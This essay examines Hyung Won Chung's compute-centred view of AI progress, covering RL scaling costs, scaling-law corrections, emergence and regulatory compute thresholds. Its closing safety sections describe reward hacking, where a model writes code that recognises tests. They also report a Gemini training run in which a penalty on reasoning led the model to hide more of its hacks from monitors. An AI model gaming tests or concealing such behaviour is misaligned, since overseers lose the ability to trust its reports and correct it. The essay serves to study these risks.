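In *The most underreported and important story in AI right now*, Gary Marcus (2025) wrote that "pure scaling has not worked". He noted that xAI's Grok 3 had 15 times the compute of Grok 2 but still made basic mistakes. He criticized the scaling hypothesis but allowed that scaling might be part of the solution. The mistakes show that the model was unreliable, but they are little evidence of how fast models were improving.

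Marcus made a better argument in 2022, when he warned that scaling laws measure how well a model predicts text, which is not the same as comprehension. A model can lower its average error by getting better at celebrity gossip without improving much at mathematics. Marcus also observed that developers were demonstrating the benefits of longer reasoning mainly in mathematics and coding, where they can generate large amounts of verified data, and he doubted that the approach would work as well on open-ended problems.

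Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, thinks the field is returning to an "age of research" after an age of scaling that lasted from about 2020 to 2025. According to *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025), he predicts that another hundredfold increase in scale would make a difference but not transform what models can do. His prediction contradicts the scaling hypothesis, but Chung could accept it, since he was already looking for a better training objective.

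Toby Ord's objection in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* affects Chung more directly, because it concerns the objective Chung turned to. Ord compared two of OpenAI's charts for o1 on AIME, a mathematics competition. With 100 times as much inference compute, which lets a model reason for longer, the score rose from about 20% to 80%. With 100 times as much reinforcement learning compute, it rose from about 33% to 66%. Ord takes the second slope to be half the first, so the rise from 20% to 80% would require 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning compute.

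This figure depends on how one reads the charts, but it is very large on each of these readings. A gain of 33 points per hundredfold increase implies about 4,300 times the compute. A later chart covering o1 and o3 shows the score rising from about 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase, which implies about 7,400 times the compute.

Ord then estimates how much more compute it would take to match the jump from one GPT generation to the next. Each generation used about 100 times more pretraining compute than the last, and earlier studies suggest that inference compute would have to rise 1,000-fold for the same benefit. Reinforcement learning needs twice as many factors of ten as inference, so its compute would have to rise about 1,000,000-fold. At Chung's rate of ten times more compute every five years for the same money, that would take 30 years.

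Early gains nonetheless required little extra compute, because developers had used so little for reinforcement learning. The table extends Ord's calculation, with pretraining compute set to 1.

| Reinforcement learning compute | Total training compute | Increase in total |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 to 0.1 | 1.01 to 1.1 | 1.09 times |
| 0.1 to 1 | 1.1 to 2 | 1.8 times |
| 1 to 10 | 2 to 11 | 5.5 times |
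| 10 to 100 | 11 to 101 | 9.2 times |

A chart from xAI suggested that Grok 4 had received equal amounts of the two kinds of training by July 2025. In November 2025 Ord still expected "another jump or two" in reasoning from reinforcement learning, after which further gains would come mainly from longer reasoning. Developers pay for training once, but they pay for longer reasoning every time someone uses the model.

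Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts that longer outputs account for much of the benefit of reinforcement learning, but it calls Ord's data thin. It cites an experiment in which a better training algorithm more than doubled the slope. By Ord's reasoning, doubling the slope would cut the required increase from 10,000-fold to 100-fold. But the experiment used much less compute than o1 or o3, so the improvement may not hold at their scale.

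Epoch AI also argues that the cost of running a model at a given level of ability falls by a factor of roughly five to ten each year. In April 2025, o4-mini used around 43 million output tokens to score about 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. That December, GPT-5.2 matched the score with about 5 million tokens, at about a third of the cost. Today's costs may therefore be temporary, although smaller models trained to imitate larger ones often do better on benchmarks than in general use.

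Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* adds that costs can rise because models are doing larger tasks. If an eight-hour task costs eight times as much as a one-hour task, the cost relative to a human worker's pay has not changed. The post suggests that most progress in 2025 was of this kind, but its graphs illustrate the idea with invented data, so they don't measure how much of the progress was.

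Training compute also still brings benefits that longer reasoning cannot easily replace. MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* reports that models trained with more compute score higher at any inference budget. A model trained with a tenth of the compute needs about 25 times the inference compute to get the same result. That ratio is fairly close to the trade-off Ord assumed, but the findings count against his suggestion that developers may be losing the ability to turn compute into intelligence.

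### Results in mathematics

In July 2025, five months after Marcus's article, language models reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Patel cited this result to Sutton as a sign that reinforcement learning can give a language model the goal of getting problems right.

Progress had not stalled in early 2025, when Marcus wrote that AI companies were making only "mild improvements". He had expected longer reasoning to help most in mathematics and coding, but a gold medal was more than a mild improvement. Sutskever could reply that the result came from new research ideas as well as greater scale.

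Sutton's objection largely stands, because success in mathematics does not test whether AI can learn a model of an unfamiliar world and then plan with it. He granted Patel that a system can have the goal of finding a proof. But he called mathematics different, because a system can work out the consequences of its assumptions, whereas it has to learn from experience how the physical world behaves. In 2026 he told Sequoia Capital that the rules of mathematics are already known, and that AI still could not learn a model of an unfamiliar world and plan with it. The Olympiad result also does not settle Ord's argument, which concerns how much compute each gain requires. Redwood Research thinks that some of the key advances behind the result probably came from using much more inference compute relative to the cost of human work, and Ord expects such gains to become expensive.

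Models' success in mathematics does not show that scale alone was responsible, because people have also built tools that make a model's work easier to check. One is Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. Lean does not determine which steps a model tries, so it suits Chung's preference for specifying the goal and leaving the method open. But Brooks would count the work of building Lean as part of what the success required. To measure how much compute contributed, researchers would have to give the same problems and tools to models that differed only in training compute.

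## What the view implies for prediction and safety

Early in his Stanford lecture, Chung used a pen to explain why he thinks people can predict the course of AI research. Gravity pulls a dropped pen down, and air resistance pushes up on it. The effect of the air depends on how the pen tumbles and is too complicated for a simple formula, but the pen is heavy enough that gravity dominates. A person can therefore ignore the air and still predict the fall well, using the rule that an object falls ½gt² in time t, where g is the acceleration due to gravity.

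Chung's method is to find the dominant force, understand it and work out where it leads. He thinks prediction usually fails because many strong forces interact. He thinks AI is closer to having a single dominant force than the weekly stream of new models and results suggests, because cheaper compute drives so much of the research. He wanted only a sense of direction, and he set a low bar for accuracy. If a researcher's accuracy rises from 1% to 10%, ten predictions in a hundred come true, and one of those may matter more than all the others.

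Comparing the falling price of compute to gravity makes AI forecasting look easier than it is. Compute gets cheaper only while companies keep designing better chips, whereas gravity doesn't depend on what people do. Physicists also know exactly how gravity moves a pen, but a forecaster who knew the price of compute in 2030 would still have to estimate how much laboratories will buy, how much it will reduce their models' error, and what those models will be able to do.

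### Cheaper compute and higher spending

Chung's tenfold rise every five years is about 58% a year, which is roughly consistent with recent prices. Epoch AI estimates that chip performance per dollar has grown by 49% a year since 2023, with a 90% range of 36% to 66%. Growth was only 6% a year until mid-2024, then sped up sharply as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. The estimate gives less weight to operations on fewer bits, so it leaves out the gains from lower-precision arithmetic that Chung had counted.

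Laboratories have increased their use of compute much faster than its price has fallen. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) estimates that the compute used to train the most advanced language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. The cost of training them has risen 3.5-fold a year.

| Trend | Growth per year | Growth over five years | Time to grow tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute per dollar, Chung's figure | 1.58 times | 10 times | 5 years |
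| Chip performance per dollar since 2023 | 1.49 times | 7.3 times | 5.8 years |
| Cost of frontier training | 3.5 times | 525 times | 1.8 years |
| Frontier training compute | 5 times | 3,125 times | 1.4 years |

Higher spending contributed a factor of 3.5 and cheaper chips a factor of 1.49, which multiply to 5.2, close to the observed fivefold growth. On a logarithmic scale, spending accounts for about three quarters of the growth and cheaper chips for one quarter. Chung named the driving force as cheaper compute "and associated scaling", which could include spending. But he trusted the trend because it had lasted for more than a century, and the spending boom has not lasted that long.

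Spending cannot keep growing at this rate for long. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work* (2026), Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, and its compute spending is quadrupling every year. At that rate, it would reach about $41 trillion a year in five years, more than the US economy now produces. If spending levelled off and training compute grew only because prices improved, the hundredfold increase that Ord associates with one GPT generation would take about 11.5 years instead of just under three.

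A slowdown in compute growth would change the timing of Chung's prediction more than its direction. In the earlier invented example, the two methods' curves cross at 194 times the starting compute. The general method catches up after 3.3 years if compute grows fivefold a year, but needs about 13 years if growth comes from cheaper chips alone. A laboratory choosing between the methods today would want to know which growth rate to expect.

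### Predicting a model's error

Scaling laws are the closest thing AI has to a formula like ½gt² for falling objects. OpenAI's 2020 law implied that laboratories should spend most of any extra compute on larger models. DeepMind's 2022 correction, the Chinchilla law, implied that they should increase model size and data together. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) gives the exponents relating model size to compute as about 0.88 for the first law and 0.50 for the second. With 100 times the compute, a laboratory would train a model 58 times larger on 1.7 times the data under the 2020 law, or a model ten times larger on ten times the data under Chinchilla.

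The cause of the difference is still in dispute. *Did Scaling Laws Collapse?* (2026) examines a viral Chinese article that blamed it on a bug that had supposedly wasted a trillion dollars of compute. Researchers have offered more ordinary explanations. A study covered in *Logarithmic-time Schedules* closed the gap by changing its method of counting operations, its learning-rate warmup and its optimizer tuning. But *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) largely reproduced the discrepancy in tiny two-layer transformers and resolved it without changing the learning-rate schedule.

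The Chinchilla law has needed correction too. It treats the loss as a sum:

L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, E is the loss that no amount of scaling can remove, and the other letters are fitted constants. The formula adds separate terms for size and data, so extra data lowers the predicted loss by the same amount for a small model as for a large one. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026) found in *Skaling* that increasing size and data together lowers the loss by more than the two separate effects combined. They therefore raised the sum of the first two terms to a fitted power, k.

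For example, suppose each of those terms equals 1 and k is 0.5. Their sum is 2, and its square root is 1.41. Halving one term lowers the result by 0.19, but halving both lowers it by 0.41, which is more than twice as much. In the Chinchilla formula, halving both would have exactly twice the effect of halving one.

When Videau and colleagues predicted the loss of models well beyond the range they had fitted, the new formula cut the average error from 5.2% to 0.7% on their own training runs. On another team's larger set of runs, it cut the error only from 2.5% to 2.3%. An error of 5% matters because most studies report that loss falls roughly as compute to the power −0.05, so ten times the compute lowers it by only about 11%. The choice of formula also affects planning, since the recommended amount of data per parameter at frontier scale differs by a factor of 100 between the two.

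Refitting a scaling law can even reverse its recommendations. For a laboratory with only 25 billion distinct tokens, an earlier study recommended smaller models trained for more passes over the data. When *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) refitted the underlying Chinchilla constants, the same method favoured larger models.

None of these corrections challenges the claim that more compute lowers the loss, which is all Chung's argument requires, but one does affect long-range forecasts. Wei told the Stanford class that the 2020 trend had held over seven orders of magnitude of compute without levelling off. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* argues that the loss should not follow a straight line on a logarithmic plot, because it has a floor. Extending the straight line far enough will therefore overestimate the improvement.

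### From error to ability

Even a perfect forecast of a model's loss would not be enough to predict what the model can do. *The Most Expensive Assumption in AI* describes the researcher Sara Hooker's argument that scaling laws reliably predict only pretraining loss, while results on practical tasks are "murky or inconsistent".

Wei had measured how inconsistent they are. He plotted accuracy against compute for 202 tasks, most of them from BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests for language models. He gave the class these rounded figures:

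| As compute grew, accuracy | Share of tasks |
|---|---|
| Stayed near zero, then rose suddenly (emergent) | 33% |
| Improved smoothly | 29% |
| Stayed flat | 22% |
| Showed no correlation | 13% |
| Got worse | 2% |

A forecaster could extrapolate a smooth trend on fewer than a third of the tasks. The emergent and flat tasks, 55% of the total, look alike in small models because accuracy is near zero on both. About three in five of these tasks improved sharply within the range Wei studied. A listener asked whether anything in the loss had indicated which ones would improve, and Wei said he had not noticed anything. Some of the flat tasks may have needed a larger model.

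A trend can also reverse as models get larger. Wei described prompting models to repeat "All that glisters is not glib". A very small model copies the sentence correctly. A somewhat larger one has learned the original saying and ends with "gold", while a much larger one has also learned the saying but follows the instruction. Someone who had tested only the two smaller models would have predicted that larger models do worse at this task.

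Some researchers think emergence is mostly an artefact of the metric. *The scaling hypothesis* cites a 2023 paper by Schaeffer as the main critique. In an invented example, a test accepts a ten-token answer only if every token is right, and the model has the same, independent chance of getting each token right.

| Chance of getting each token right | Chance of getting the whole answer right |
|---|---|
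| 50% | 0.1% |
| 70% | 2.8% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 99% | 90% |

The model improves steadily at predicting single tokens, but its score on a test of whole answers stays near zero and then rises sharply. When a listener raised this critique, Wei agreed that changing the metric changes the graph but insisted that the abilities are real. The two positions are compatible. People usually need the whole answer, so the jump matters in practice, but researchers who track single tokens might be able to predict it.

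They can do so only if they already know which ability to look for. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) gives the example of Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, which turned out to be unusually good at controlling what it writes in its reasoning. Nobody knew this when the model was released because the benchmark for it did not exist yet.

Averages over many tests are easier to extrapolate. The best score on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index has risen steadily by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning models. Models without such reasoning gained 6 points a year. Forecasters could not have predicted this difference from the long-run growth of training compute, since it came with a new way of training. The difference counts against Chung's suggestion that they can ignore every force except compute, but it supports what he said about the training objective.

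### Chung's own forecasts

Chung said in April 2024 that the training objective was the bottleneck, and the progress of reasoning models has since supported him. However, he may already have known about o1, so his forecast is weak evidence of how well his method works for someone outside the AI labs.

Chung's half-joking forecast about chip design is hard to evaluate because he gave no date for machines to overtake people and no way to test it. He said only that the remark would sound more serious in two years. The closest evidence is about AI research in general. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) concludes that AI is automating some parts of AI research and development but has not significantly accelerated the process as a whole.

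Chung made his third forecast in a July 2025 talk about leverage, meaning anything that produces much more output from little or no extra input. He borrowed three kinds from the investor Naval Ravikant: human labour, capital, and code and media. Chung argued that AI agents combine labour with code and media, because an agent does a person's work and can be copied like software. He expected this combination to become the main source of new wealth.

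He thought the most important use of AI for humanity was to speed up science. He pictured expert knowledge as scattered spikes and AI as an envelope that connects them. Researchers could gain a lot just by combining what specialists already know. He also expected future models to generate new ideas and knowledge, and perhaps to reason better than human scientists. He said this was still rare, and that he had heard only vague anecdotes, such as o3 helping some scientists come up with ideas.

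In October 2025 an OpenAI vice president wrongly announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. *OpenAI's 'Breakthrough' Is a Sobering Reality Check* (Olson, 2025) reported that the model had only found existing answers online, which is closer to Chung's envelope than to new knowledge. AI systems have since proved new results in mathematics, so the forecast of new knowledge has come true.

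Chung's record is therefore good but short, and he did not calculate any of these forecasts from the price of compute. He reached the one about the objective by asking which built-in assumption had stopped being useful, and that question seems to have helped him more than the trend in compute prices did.

### Less structure and less oversight

Chung did not discuss AI safety in the Stanford lecture or the leverage talk. His closest remark at Stanford, about machines learning to see differently from people, concerned performance, so it would be unfair to read it as a view on risk. In the leverage talk, he said one advantage of agents is that people can copy them without asking anyone's permission. He did not discuss how this would also make it harder to keep track of what all the copies are doing. The implications below come from other people or follow from his argument, and he has not endorsed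 them.

A system with less human structure may be harder to inspect. Engineers can check each step of a fixed workflow, but an agent trained end to end chooses its own steps. Such an agent usually still writes out its reasoning in ordinary language, which helps people check its work unless training makes that reasoning misleading.

Rewarding results also allows reward hacking, in which a model earns the reward without doing what the designers wanted. For example, a model rewarded when its code passes a set of tests might write code that recognises those tests and returns the expected answers. The "Don't teach. Incentivize" approach lets a model find better methods than people would have taught it, but it also allows exploits like this.

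Reward hacking may lead to worse behaviour. Golechha, Black and Bloom, in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, describe a 2025 Anthropic experiment in which models that learned to hack coding tasks went on to misbehave in unrelated situations. But *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* reports that two open models, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120b, did not become badly misaligned when trained on a large set of hackable coding tasks. Reward hacking is a problem in itself, but it is less clear when it leads to more dangerous behaviour.

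In October 2026 Google described a training run in which an attempt to discourage reward hacking helped to hide it. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) explains that a penalty for taking shortcuts had accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. The run was small and did not contribute to any product. According to results Cheng quotes from Google's safety report, signs of reward hacking in the model's solutions rose by 26% during training, while words related to hacking became 61% less common in its reasoning. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

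If the 26% reflects the number of hacks, then for every 100 hacks at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number the model didn't mention in its reasoning rose from 11 to 46. Someone who monitored only the reasoning would have seen less talk of hacking and concluded that the penalty was working. In a comparable run where the reasoning was hidden from the penalty, the model kept mentioning its hacks at about the same rate. The penalty therefore probably caused the drop in mentions, although the evidence comes from one small run and one comparison.

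Google cites the case as a reason not to penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. Chung would also leave the reasoning alone, but his aim is to let the model find better methods, while Google wants to keep the reasoning honest enough to monitor. His approach would not have prevented the hacking, since the model was hacking before the penalty changed how it wrote its reasoning.

### Whether alignment improves with compute

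Chung's argument can also support a more hopeful view. Alignment methods, which aim to make AI systems do what their designers intend, might themselves be general methods that improve with compute. A list of forbidden behaviours is structure in Chung's sense, because it is limited to what its writers thought of. A reward model learned from people's judgements can cover cases nobody listed, and a larger one may detect hacks that a smaller one misses. At Stanford, Chung called such learned objectives "a great paradigm", though he had doubts about the existing method.

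Extra compute also makes the supervised model better at finding the reward model's mistakes. A chess program cannot win by exploiting scoring errors, so researchers could trust the results as they added compute. But a reward model can give wrong scores, and more training against it may then produce more convincing failures. Chung's advice to compare scaling curves would be useful here, because researchers could enlarge the monitor and the monitored model together and measure whether the share of hacks that the monitor catches rises or falls.

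### Compute as a regulatory lever

If ability depends heavily on compute, governments can use compute to decide which models need scrutiny. They can apply such a rule before anyone knows what a model can do, which is useful when abilities are hard to predict. *Compute & Hardware* lists a reporting threshold of 10^25 FLOPs in the European Union's AI Act and one of 10^26 in a since-revoked US executive order. Epoch AI estimates that xAI used about 5 × 10^26 FLOPs to train Grok 4, or 50 times the European threshold.

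This lever is easier to use when only a few companies can afford the largest training runs, but falling prices gradually weaken it. At the recent rate, the cost of reaching a fixed compute threshold falls by 90% in about six years, which puts it within reach of many more developers. Epoch AI projects that there will be tens to hundreds of models above 10^26 FLOPs by 2030.

Governments could raise the threshold to keep the number of models above it manageable, but that would exempt models as large as the ones that worry them today. As MIRI's estimate implies, a developer can also stay below a threshold on training compute and make up the difference with longer reasoning, which the threshold would not count.
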